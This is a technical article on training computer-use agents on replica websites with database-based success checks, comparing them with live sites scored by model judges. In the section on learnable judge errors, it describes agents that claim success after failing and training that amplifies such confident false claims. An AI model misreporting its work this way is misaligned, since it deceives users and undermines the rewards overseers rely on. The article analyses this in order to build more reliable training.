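# Training computer-use agents on replica websites with programmatic success checks

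## Why success is hard to confirm on live websites

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the interface a person would use, by clicking, typing and scrolling. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "move my Friday booking to Saturday", and works through the pages of a website until it reports that it has finished. Developers train such agents largely on recorded attempts. The agent tries many tasks, and training makes the behaviour from successful attempts more likely, but on a live website it is hard to tell which attempts succeeded.

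A live site is a public website run by someone else, so the developer can neither reset it nor look at its records. Developers commonly show screenshots of the attempt to a second model and ask it whether the agent did the task, but that model sometimes rewards work the agent never did. They can instead train on a replica, a site they control that stands in for a live one. A replica may be self-hosted software, a copy of a known site or an app generated for the purpose, and a program can check its stored data to see whether the agent succeeded. Replicas lose some realism, and stored data does not settle every question about a task, so some developers also use a judging model alongside the program. Whether a replica is worth the lost realism depends on how much harm is done by relying on a judging model for rewards.

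### What the agent sees and does

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early set of self-hosted test sites, gives the agent the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab at each step. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's relevant elements with their roles and text. The agent responds with one action: click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address. It identifies an element by screen coordinates or by a number attached to the element. Other agents work from screenshots, including those that Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained in *WebGym*, a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites.

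A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T) in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. The number of steps, T, ranges from a handful to hundreds; the rollouts that Bai and colleagues collected averaged 13.2 steps. The sequence leaves out the site's database, which stores changes such as a new booking or a deleted review, so the screenshots show these changes only where a page displays them.

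### How a success label trains the agent

A reward is a number assigned to a rollout. In the simplest case, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers use it in two ways.

The first is imitation from filtered rollouts, also called rejection fine-tuning. An agent attempts each task several times, and the developer discards every rollout labelled a failure and trains the model to reproduce the actions in the rest. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, filter with a program that queries the replica's database. *Weblica* (2026) uses a model as the filter, which left 51,700 rollouts to imitate. Mislabelling a failed rollout as a success does direct harm, because the model then learns to copy the failed actions.

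Imitation has a limit even with perfect labels. Demonstrations that go right from start to finish contain no example of noticing a wrong turn and undoing it, as Pandya, Gupta and colleagues observe in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft system that generates replica apps and trains agents on them. They therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own failures too. In the group-relative form, the current agent attempts the same task G times (eight, in their runs), and the training compares each reward with the mean of its group:

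A_i = R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

The update makes the actions in rollouts with a positive A more likely and those in rollouts with a negative A less likely. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an A of +0.75 and each failure has an A of −0.25. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, but Pandya and colleagues don't, because this gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If all rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

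### What a model judge has to go on

A model judge is a language model that decides from screenshots, text or a record of actions whether a task or step succeeded. Different judges receive different inputs. Rosset and colleagues compare two judges that come with live-site benchmarks. The WebVoyager judge receives up to thirty of the most recent screenshots and the agent's final answer, without the full list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and the most relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. In *Weblica*, the judge is GPT-4o, which receives the task, the actions and the screenshots.

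A judge on a live website has no access to the site's database. It can see that the agent pressed "Save", but it can't check whether the server stored the change, whether the same entry existed before the rollout began, or whether an earlier misclick altered something on a page that no screenshot shows. For tasks that only ask for information, the judge usually has no reference answer, and an answer key would become outdated as prices and listings change. Bai and colleagues give each task a rubric, which lists the facts that a correct attempt must establish. This tells the judge what to look for but doesn't give it access to the site's records.

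*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found in its error analysis that LLM judges mistake a screen that looks right for a finished task, accept partial work, and overlook constraints in the instruction, such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park. It also found that they miss changes that don't show on screen and rely too much on the last screenshot.

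These mistakes produce two kinds of wrong label. A false success is a rollout that earns reward although the agent did not do the task. A missed success is a rollout that earns none although the agent did it. Reinforcement learning will optimise for whichever error the reward contains, as Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* cautions. (Some authors use "false success" differently, for an agent's untrue claim to have finished, whether or not anything rewards it.)

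### How many rewards are false

Let p be the agent's true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Of all rollouts, a share pt are real successes with a reward and a share (1 − p)f are failures with a reward. So:

share of rewards that are false = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes (t = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1). These rates are close to the best in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled rollouts from the web, desktops and phones. The most accurate judge accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time (p = 0.2), then over 1,000 rollouts the judge rewards 180 of its 200 successes and 80 of its 800 failures, so about 31% of the rewards are false. At p = 0.05, the same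 judge gives 45 correct rewards and 95 false ones, which raises the false share to about 68%.

The judge is just as accurate in the second case, but the agent fails more often, which gives the judge more chances to reward a failure by mistake. The ratio of false to true rewards is ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t), where p is the agent's success rate, f is the share of failures the judge accepts, and t is the share of successes it accepts. When p = 0.05, the first factor is 19. To keep false rewards under 10% of all rewards, a judge with t = 0.9 can then accept only about one failure in 190. Raising t to 1.0 barely relaxes that limit, to about one in 171.

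Success rates this low are common at the start of training. Pandya and colleagues started with a 9B model that solved 20.5% of the tasks in one of their replicas and 6.5% in another. Many judges in use are also much less accurate than the one in the worked example. The table applies the formula to rates that Rosset and colleagues measured by comparing judges with human labels on 140 web rollouts. The Universal Verifier is their own judge, which scores a rollout against a written rubric.

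| Judge | t | f | False share at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.2 | at p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 37% | 70% | 92% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 25% | 57% | 86% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1% | 6% | 22% |

The 0.01 rate in the last row is uncertain because it represents about one accepted failure in a set of 140 rollouts. On a second set of 106, the same judge accepted 8% of failures. It also rejects about a third of real successes, which is an acceptable tradeoff when p is small. A single agreement figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error. *Weblica* reports that its judge agrees with humans 88% of the time, but if only 5% of rollouts succeeded (p = 0.05), a judge that rejected everything would agree 95% of the time.

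Group-relative training also makes judge errors more harmful on hard tasks. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and the judge labels them correctly, the group has no effect on training. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that rollout gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125, so the whole update comes from the judge's mistake. With a success rate of p = 0.05, a false-accept rate of f = 0.1 and independent errors, about 38% of groups contain only failures and have at least one accepted. At p = 0.2, about 10% do. Developers often drop tasks that the agent never solves, which should help, but a noisy judge makes this filter less reliable too. If the agent fails a task four times out of four, the judge still accepts at least one attempt about a third of the time, which makes the task look solvable.

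### Random errors and errors the agent can learn

A high share of false rewards spoils a set of rollouts meant for imitation. It matters less for reinforcement learning, which depends on whether a success is *more likely* to earn reward than a failure. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes group-relative training with rewards of 0 and 1. The expected advantage of a good rollout over a bad one is (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so errors slow the learning without reversing it as long as t exceeds f. In the worked example, t − f is 0.8 whatever the value of p, so even the agent with 68% false rewards should improve. In the paper's tests on Python programming with deliberately injected errors, learning turned to unlearning at t = f, as the theory predicts.

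Other experiments also find that training can tolerate a good deal of error in the rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 on coding tasks when 5% of labels were wrong in each direction, and 0.869 when 30% were. Coin-flip rewards still gave 0.781, so the scores span a narrow range, and the runs share one random seed. If a developer knows how often the checker passes failed attempts (f) and successful ones (t), replacing the reward R with (R − f)/(t − f) can correct much of the effect of its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that this gave results close to those with clean rewards on mathematics problems.

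A model judge's errors depend on how a rollout failed, unlike the errors injected in these experiments. Sun and colleagues found that judges accepted failures three times as often as they refused successes. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the input flipped 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots, so the judges were relying heavily on the agent's account. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges of customer-service agents that work through tools rather than web pages. The agent claimed success at the end of 45% of its failed conversations in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, and judges reading the transcripts distinguished these cases from real successes only a little better than chance.

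An agent can learn to exploit this kind of error. Suppose one failure in ten ends with a confident claim of completion, and the judge accepts those about as often as it accepts real successes. The average f is still below 0.1, but within a group the confident failures get the same positive advantage as the successes. Training makes them more common, which raises f and narrows the gap between t and f. The formula for the false share is then accurate only at the start of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists keeping a judge robust under sustained training as an open problem.

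The closest direct comparison of rule-based checks and model judges uses Android tasks. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. The agent reached 54.6% on the easier tasks when trained with a rule-based check, and 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% when trained with three different model judges. The rule-based check agreed with human labels on 94.6% of rollouts and the judges on 88.8% to 92.2%, so the agents' scores differed by much more than the accuracy of their rewards. The same rule-based check also scored the finished agents, which may have inflated the gap. Even so, the results suggest that judge errors make the trained agent worse.

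### From test sites to training sites

Replicas were first used to measure agents. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues released WebArena, with 812 tasks on self-hosted applications, so that bot blocking and changing content would not distort comparisons between systems. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Benchmarks that used live sites and model judges followed, with WebVoyager in 2024 and Online-Mind2Web in 2025. Training on replicas increased in 2025, when Microsoft trained Fara-7B partly on early versions of the Echoverse apps and partly on live sites. Training on live sites also progressed for a while, and in January 2026 Bai and colleagues raised an 8B model's score from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites that were not in its training. Two months later, Chae and colleagues used a coding agent to recreate 149 websites with 7,400 tasks, each with its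 own validation program. Later in 2026, Pandya and colleagues trained an agent by imitation on twelve generated apps, then used reinforcement learning on five of them.

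## Choosing between live sites, hosted software and replicas

Training on live sites doesn't require building a site. The developer writes tasks, runs the agent on the web and pays for a model judge to score the rollouts. The alternatives all require the developer to run a site, and they differ in who writes its software and how closely it resembles the software people use.

The option that takes the least work is to install open-source software, as WebArena does for shops, forums and content management. The developer gets a complete application with its own database, menus and quirks. The choice of software is narrow, though, and *Weblica* notes that the reinforcement learning projects built on WebArena cover only a few domains.

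Engineers can instead write a copy of a particular site by hand. The copy can match the product closely, but in *Fara-1.5*, a paper on a family of Microsoft computer-use agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) judged writing copies by hand too slow for covering many domains. They had a coding agent write each app from recordings of people using the original, and people then reviewed the result over three to five rounds.

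Some generated apps, such as Echoverse's, have a server and a database. The roughly 2,800 sites that a coding agent wrote for *Weblica* are static pages with no server-side data, and they store things like shopping cart contents in the browser. A developer who owns such a replica could have a program read that storage, but *Weblica* still uses a model judge for the reward, on the grounds that many web tasks are too open-ended for a program to check.

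*Weblica* also uses recordings of real sites, which fall somewhere between a live site and a replica. The system saves each browser request and its response, then answers later requests from the saved copies with the network off. Many requests contain a timestamp or session token that changes on each visit, so they no longer match the recording. The system compares a recording with a replay, finds the parts that changed and writes rules for ignoring them. It kept 15,600 recorded sites and tasks, all of which an agent had completed offline. The pages are real and the sites can't block the agent, but a recording only has responses to requests made during recording, so it suits browsing much better than tasks that change stored data.

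### What reinforcement learning needs from a site

Pandya and colleagues name five requirements, and argue that the live web meets none of them:

- **Exact reset.** If one attempt in a group books the last free room, the next attempt faces a different task, and the difference in reward no longer reflects what the agent did. In Echoverse, every rollout gets its own copy of the database.
- **Volume of rollouts.** Their training run collected 128 rollouts per update for 50 updates, or 6,400 in all. Live sites throttle or block automated traffic.
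- **Trustworthy reward.** The verdict should rest on stored data, which only the site's owner can read.
- **Stability during a run.** A task should mean the same thing in the last rollout as in the first. On a live site, listings expire and pages change.
- **Safety of destructive actions.** On a live site, a mistaken deletion or payment affects a real account. On a replica, the developer discards the damaged copy.

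Self-hosted software, hand-built copies and generated apps can all meet these requirements if they have a database, because the developer runs the server. Recorded sites don't meet the reward requirement because they have no database to query.

How much reset and stability matter depends on the training method. Pandya and colleagues' run spread its 6,400 rollouts over 353 tasks, about 18 each, although they write of replaying the same task thousands of times. In WebGym, Bai and colleagues used a simpler method that learns only from successful rollouts and doesn't compare attempts within a group, so it doesn't need identical starting points. They also had far more tasks than rollouts, so the agent attempted most tasks only once, and a site redesign between attempts would have done little harm.

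Amazon AGI Lab has its own list of five properties for a training site. Two of them overlap with the requirements above: correct verifiers, and infrastructure that doesn't time out or reset unreliably. The other three concern what the agent finds when it gets there:

- **Realism.** The page structure, layout and scripts should be close enough to the open web for skills to carry over.
- **Explorability.** Wrong turns have to lead somewhere. If half the buttons are decoration, the agent learns a single correct path and fails when a real site departs from it.
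- **Data diversity and "hydration".** The site needs enough varied records to support many different tasks. The lab's example of a good task is to buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M, which requires searching, filtering and comparing prices over several pages. A replica shop that stocks three shirts can't pose that task.

Live sites already have all three of these, but replicas have them only to the extent that someone built them in. Two replicas that both reset perfectly can therefore differ a great deal in value.

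### The case for live sites

No set of replicas comes near the variety of the web. The WebGym training tasks cover 127,645 websites, compared with twelve apps in Echoverse and 149 recreated sites in the work of Chae and colleagues. The variety appears to matter. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from training, the agent's best score on unfamiliar websites fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. The smaller set still held about 150,000 tasks for some 36,000 rollouts, so the agent wasn't simply repeating itself. (The website count does flatter the data somewhat, because twenty sites account for about half of the tasks.)

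Tasks for live sites are also cheap to make, because no one has to build a website. Bai and colleagues collected tasks from ten existing sets and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, with the required facts sorted into groups. They then made easier tasks by dropping some of the groups. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the venue, and its rubric has nine facts in three groups. Keeping only the group about the pianist gives a three-fact task with a ready-made rubric. Awadallah and colleagues estimate that collecting verified rollouts from live sites with Microsoft's earlier pipeline cost about $1 per task.

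Finally, an agent that trains on the live web practices under the conditions it will face in use, including real cookie banners, slow pages and odd layouts. *Weblica* acknowledges that a gap remains between its generated sites and the live web.

The WebGym results show that the approach works in practice. The 8B model started slightly below GPT-4o's 27.1% on the test tasks and finished at 42.9%. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of those tasks. The 1,167 test tasks each came from a different website, none of which appeared in training. Much of the gain came from details of the training recipe. For example, cutting the maximum steps per attempt by a third raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%.

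The 42.9% is the agent's highest test score during training, which tends to overstate how well a finished agent would do. The paper reports the spread between runs for only one setting. The same judge design supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so an agent that learned to satisfy the judge would also score higher on the test. Bai and colleagues did compare the judge with human labels on 80 rollouts. Adding the rubrics made GPT-4o stricter: a larger share of the rollouts it accepted were real successes, but it also rejected more real successes. They preferred the stricter judge for training, which makes sense for an agent that fails most of the time.

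Websites blocked a growing share of rollouts as training went on. The researchers could only limit the problem, by using GPT-4o to recognise block pages and no longer sending the agent to those sites. This keeps the run going, but the training set shifts towards sites that tolerate bots, and a shop or airline with strict defences may drop out early.

Speed is a weaker objection to live sites than it seems. Bai and colleagues' system collected 1,800 rollouts in half an hour with 128 processors and 24 high-end GPUs. In *Weblica*, serving sites locally cut the time per browser action from about 1.5 seconds to 50–150 milliseconds but sped up training by only 30–40% overall, probably because the model's own computation takes up much of the remaining time.

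### A better judge for live sites

If the judge is the weak point of live training, a developer might do better to improve the judge than to build replicas. The most careful attempt to do so is Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, which changes how a judge works in several ways.

The verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before seeing the rollout, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so evidence from the middle of a long rollout still counts. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, and a disagreement between the scores can reveal a claim the agent made up. A further pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty added to a purchase.

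It also separates two verdicts that other judges combine. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available

The sum covers only the criteria that apply. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the criterion for ordinary blueberries doesn't count when organic ones are in stock. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

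Pandya and colleagues cite the work on the Universal Verifier as bringing false successes close to zero. The verifier's outcome verdicts support this claim on one set of rollouts, but less clearly on the other, where it accepted 8% of failures. The process score's false acceptance rates on the two sets were 4% and 20%.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from separating process and outcome. Rosset and colleagues credit the combined effect of all their changes, and estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people. A stronger underlying model also helps. When they gave the older WebJudge the same model that the Universal Verifier uses, GPT-5.2, the share of failures it accepted on the first set fell from 22% to 7%. But WebJudge then rejected 57% of real successes, up from 33%, and it still accepted 26% of failures on the second set.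 The new design therefore also helps the Universal Verifier accept few failures without rejecting most real successes.

Any judge of this kind is also limited to what the recorded rollouts show. The people who supplied the reference labels worked from the same recordings, without access to the sites' databases, and they missed things too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators on the second set changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. A false-success rate near zero therefore means the judge rarely accepts what a careful person would reject from the same screenshots.

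The Universal Verifier's missed successes also increase the number of rollouts a developer needs. With a judge that accepts 68% of real successes, the developer has to collect about one and a half times as many successes to get the same number of training examples. The extra collection is a modest burden on a replica, where rollouts are plentiful, and a larger one on live sites that already limit traffic.

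Awadallah and colleagues use the Universal Verifier to choose live-site rollouts for the Fara-1.5 models to imitate. Their correctness check uses the process score, with a threshold of 0.8, so a rollout that ends at a login page can pass. They check separately for efficiency and for whether the agent asks permission when it should. Imitating a rollout that ends at a login page is reasonable, since the agent behaved sensibly up to that point. The process score would be a riskier reward for reinforcement learning, because it can reward unfinished tasks.

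### Tasks behind a login

Even with a perfect judge, an agent trained on live sites would get little practice at tasks that change anything. Booking a room, sending a message and paying a bill all require an account, and each attempt has real consequences. Amazon AGI Lab warns that a half-trained agent may delete data or buy a $5,000 item. Even with test accounts, a message would reach someone's inbox, a booking would take a room from another guest, and nothing would undo either before the next attempt. Pandya and colleagues point out that this is why live-site benchmarks consist mostly of looking things up.

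*Fara-1.5* shows how much a responsible developer has to leave out of live-site demonstrations. The agent that produced them wasn't allowed to create accounts or post on forums. When it needed information, it asked a second model playing the user, but a filter first checked the question against a list of forbidden subjects, including real logins, checkouts, messages and final booking steps. If the question touched on one of these, the system stopped the rollout and discarded it. The demonstrations therefore stop before the steps that complete a purchase or send a message.

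To teach those steps, Awadallah and colleagues added six replicas, which cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. The agent can send an email or make a booking on a replica, and the system resets the database afterwards. Microsoft had trained the earlier Fara-7B always to stop before an irreversible action. The replicas made it possible to train Fara-1.5 to ask the user for approval and then finish the task.

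Fara-1.5 was thus clearly trained on both kinds of site. It learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so its training avoided the heaviest demands for resetting sites and repeating tasks. Accounts of Fara-7B differ. Pandya and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with both Fara papers, count it as trained on both too, but Awadallah and colleagues describe the original pipeline as collecting rollouts from live websites and present the replicas as an addition for Fara-1.5.

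Some tasks that require no login still need a replica because real sites block the traffic. Developers of training sites often want thousands of agents exploring the same pages at once. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," Div Garg told the New York Times, in an article that The Star also published in December 2025 as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*. Garg runs AGI, a startup that builds such replicas and is separate from Amazon's AGI Lab.

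### Buying a replica, and the copyright question

Developers can buy replicas instead of building them. The products of Garg's company included Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail, which imitate Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. The company had raised $10 million from Menlo Ventures and other investors when The Star carried the story. Two other startups, Plato and Matrices, sell similar sites. These startups sell to AI companies, and some have put replicas on the public internet as advertisements.

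The market has since grown beyond copies of single websites. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets, email and chat threads. The company's backers include individual employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An agent there might have to read a complaint in one program and act on it in another, which isn't possible in a copy of a single shop's website.

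A close copy of a known site carries a legal risk. In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines discovered that AGI had put up a near-perfect replica of the airline's website, with the same menus for flights, hotels and rental cars and United's name and logo. They sent a takedown notice alleging that the site violated the company's copyrights. Garg renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo, and told reporters he wasn't worried about further legal action. John Qian, the founder of Matrices, largely agreed, but acknowledged that the law in this area was not completely settled.

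Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the reporters that training AI on these copies could violate the copyrights of companies such as United, but that judges might eventually decide that copyright law permits it. She complained more broadly that AI companies were "shooting first and asking questions later".

Garg's changes dealt with the most visible part of the problem, but they leave open whether a developer may copy the arrangement of the pages, which is much of what makes the replica useful for training. Copyright generally protects creative expression, such as text, images and some aspects of design, but not function. A replica that lets an agent search for flights by date therefore carries less copyright risk than one that reproduces United's wording and graphics.

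A developer can lower the risk by copying a type of application instead of a specific product. Pandya and colleagues do this in Echoverse, where the lodging site works like other lodging sites but doesn't replicate any one of them. The agent then learns less about the layout of a specific site, which matters mainly when the customer wants an agent for that site rather than general skill. Open-source software avoids most of the risk because its licence allows others to run it.

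Live sites carry legal risk too. Many of them bar bots, and in November 2025 Amazon sued the startup Perplexity over AI that automated shopping on Amazon's site, according to The Star. That case concerns a product for shoppers rather than training, but a developer who sends thousands of agents to a site that forbids them could be sued as well as blocked.

### Matching the site to the task

The evidence for live training is strongest for finding information on public sites, where variety matters most and a failed attempt does no damage. Its weaknesses grow when success depends on changing stored data. A general-purpose agent needs to do both kinds of task, so it makes sense to divide its training between different kinds of site, as Fara-1.5 does. The choice of site should depend on the task. Replicating a news site, for example, would reduce variety in order to provide a database that the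 agent never changes.

Some agents fail at a single control rather than at a whole workflow. To train these agents, Pandya and colleagues generate many small sites around the same control, including 100 for choosing dates, so that they can't succeed by memorising one layout.

| Kind of task | Where to train | Source of the reward | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and comparing public information | Live sites | Model judge with a rubric, or a known answer where one exists | Blocking, changing pages and false successes |
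| Browsing public pages in runs that must be repeatable | Recorded sites | Model judge | No responses to requests that nobody recorded |
| Working in common types of software, such as a forum or a shop's back office | Self-hosted open-source software | Program that queries the database | Few types of software to choose from |
| Using one particular product | Hand-built copy | Program, if the copy stores its data | Slow to build, with a copyright risk |
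| Booking, paying, sending or editing behind a login | Generated app with a database | Program that compares the data before and after | Realism depends on how much of the workflow the app supports |
| Operating a single control, such as a date picker | Many small generated sites | Program that checks the submitted value | Little practice at longer workflows |

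## Building a replica that can be broken and reset

A replica has to reset after an agent's mistakes, but it also has to let the agent finish the task, and newly generated apps often don't. Builders follow much the same steps whatever their method: they choose the workflows, write the interface and backend, fill the database, test the site by operating it, and set up a way to restore it.

### Choosing the workflows

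Zhou and colleagues planned WebArena by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They noted the goal of each visit, sorted the sites into categories and built one site for each of the four most prominent categories: a shop, a forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing a shop's content. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia because people often consult these during a task.

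Later projects chose which sites to copy in other ways. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), from Garg's startup AGI, presents copies of eleven consumer sites. The team chose sites with heavy traffic and a wide range of controls, such as airline seat maps and payment forms. Chae and colleagues took their 149 sites from the site lists of two existing benchmarks. They trained on 97 of the copies, leaving out any site that appears in the test tasks so that they could test on unfamiliar sites.

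Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, wanted their 94 mock apps, which they call CUA-Gym-Hub, to reflect office work. They matched the occupational groups in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, to categories of software. They then divided the building effort among the categories in proportion to use:

w_c = f_c / (sum of f over all categories)

Here f_c is how often category c appears in the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates software use from logs of AI agents' traffic. Categories below about 1% of the total got no app.

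After choosing a site, developers must decide which of its features to build, since most features of a site such as a bank's don't matter for a given set of tasks. Pandya and colleagues base this decision on depth. They call a replica deep if the agent can complete every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish through the interface, and each workflow changes the stored data in a way that is precise enough to check. A banking app with no mortgage calculator can still be deep if no task calls for one, but a lodging site is shallow if its booking form can't record the number of guests, however many pages the site has.

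To support a workflow, a replica must reproduce the real product's behavior as well as its pages. Permissions and error messages must follow the same logic as the original. A sent message must appear in the recipient's inbox, and cancelling a meeting must remove it from both calendars. Early choices must also limit what the agent can do later, because otherwise the steps of the workflow are unrelated.

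A replica's depth depends on its task set, so adding a task can make a deep replica shallow. An email app whose only task is to star a message would also meet the definition, because that task requires so little of the app. Pandya and colleagues add that a workflow should be worth improving, which rules out such cases but is a matter of judgement.

### Writing the interface and the backend

WebArena uses existing applications. Its GitLab site runs the actual GitLab software, so it has the real product's permissions and error messages.

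The REAL copies are written from scratch with React and Next.js, two common tools for building web interfaces. Each copy keeps its data in local storage, a small store that the browser maintains for each site, instead of in a server database. The data survives page reloads and is available in every tab. AGI can therefore host one public copy of each site for everyone, and researchers have nothing to install. But because the data stays in a single browser, an email that one agent sends can't reach a second agent on another machine.

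VeriEnv, a system built by Chae and colleagues, uses a coding agent to build each replica. The agent receives screenshots of the real site and writes the application, a database, scripts to start and reset the site, and a small Python library that lets other programs query the database. It then operates the running site through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a program, and fixes the faults it finds. Building a site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. At that rate, all 149 sites cost about $540.

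Screenshots of a site don't show the rules behind its pages, such as whether a discount code works on sale items or what happens when two people try to book the last room. The coding agent has to guess these rules or leave them out.

For CUA-Gym-Hub, Wang and colleagues start with a planning agent, which reads the real product's documentation, collects screenshots and writes a specification. The specification includes the page layouts, the kinds of record the app must store and a ranked list of features. A development agent then writes the app, and a testing agent operates every control and reports what doesn't match. The agents communicate only through files.

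The apps in CUA-Gym-Hub are fairly small. The median app has about 5,700 lines of code, 14 page routes and five kinds of record, while EchoStay, the lodging site in Echoverse, has about 87 routes and 23 database tables. The two papers may count routes differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that EchoStay supports longer workflows. CUA-Gym-Hub has many more apps than Echoverse.

### Specifying every path in advance

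In all of these methods, a builder writes the site first and then finds out which tasks are possible on it. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order by first describing the site as a finite state machine, which lists every situation the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A coding agent then writes a website that is supposed to behave the same way.

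A state is a pair s = (p, σ), where p is the current page and σ is the set of values that matter on it, such as the search text or the contents of the cart. Each action a has a precondition and an effect:

- If the precondition fails, the state stays as it is.
- If the precondition holds, the effect determines exactly one next state.

Suppose a product page has a size (unset, S, M or L) and a colour (unset, blue or red), which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible settings. "Add to cart" requires both values to be set. A program can find a route to the goal by breadth-first search, which tries every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on. To put a medium blue shirt in the cart, it would choose M, choose blue and then add to cart. This three-action route is the shortest possible, because the search checks all shorter routes first.

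One language model proposes the machine, a second checks it and a third revises it, until every goal state has at least one route to it. The specification also gives each control a unique identifier that the website must use, so a program can turn a route into clicks and typing and replay it on the finished site. Wu and colleagues keep the routes that run without error, and a language model writes a task to fit each one. They collected 11,663 demonstrations on 29 sites, with an average of 21.9 steps. Specifying and building the sites cost $109, or about $3.80 each, close to VeriEnv's price.

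Every task then has a known solution, and no one has to judge whether a demonstration succeeded. But the search covers only behaviour in the specification, and each added variable multiplies the number of states.

Broken controls are harder to notice with this method. If a date picker doesn't work on the finished site, every route that uses it fails on replay, and Wu and colleagues discard those routes. Their automatic repair step runs only when the site fails to build, so it doesn't fix the date picker. The remaining demonstrations are all correct, but the agent never practises choosing a date.

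### Filling the database

Zhou and colleagues imported data from real sites into WebArena. Their GitLab site has both popular projects with many open issues and small personal projects, and they created user accounts with different permissions and histories.

Pandya and colleagues also use public data where they can get it. EchoStay contains about 3,700 listings from Inside Airbnb, a public dataset of short-term rentals, and the Echoverse forum has 2.55 million real comments. Suitable public data doesn't exist for private information like email, bank accounts and health records, so a program generates it under rules that keep it consistent. For example, a bank account's balance has to match its transactions.

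CUA-Gym-Hub separates the data from the app, and each task loads its own data before the rollout begins. The same mail app can open with an empty inbox, a few urgent threads about a deadline, or a large backlog, so one app can support thousands of tasks without code changes.

A replica needs a fixed date as well as fixed data. If a task asks for a table next Friday and the site uses today's date, the correct booking changes every week. REAL and Echoverse both use a fixed date. The REAL copies also let a developer trigger failures and delays by adding settings to the web address that opens the site. For example, the Uber lookalike can fail to find a driver or take longer to confirm a ride. On a live site, an agent encounters such problems only by chance, and a developer can't repeat them.

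### Testing the site by operating it

Human ratings of VeriEnv show why a builder has to operate a replica as well as look at it. Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students to rate sites and tasks, with two students on each of two sets of 15. The sites scored 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. They did less well when the students used them:

| Function | Share that worked |
| --- | --- |
| Navigation | 100% |
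| Forms | 100% |
| Login | 95% |
| Sign-up | 94% |
| Filters | 88% |
| Search | 81% |

Chae and colleagues report an average of 90%, but the simple mean of these six figures is 93%. The sample is also small. If the search figure comes from 30 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

A search box looks the same whether or not it returns the right results, so a high score for appearance is weak evidence that search works. Search and filters were the weakest functions, and many tasks depend on them. If their faults occur independently, both would work only about 71% of the time (0.81 × 0.88) for a task that needs both. The ratings also cover each function separately, so a site could pass all six even if a booking made on one page never appeared in the list of bookings on another.

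Wang and colleagues set a stopping rule for CUA-Gym-Hub. The testing agent grades each fault by severity, and the development agent keeps working until no faults remain in the two most severe grades. If an app still has such faults after a fixed number of rounds, a person reviews it, and it stays out of the collection until someone fixes them.

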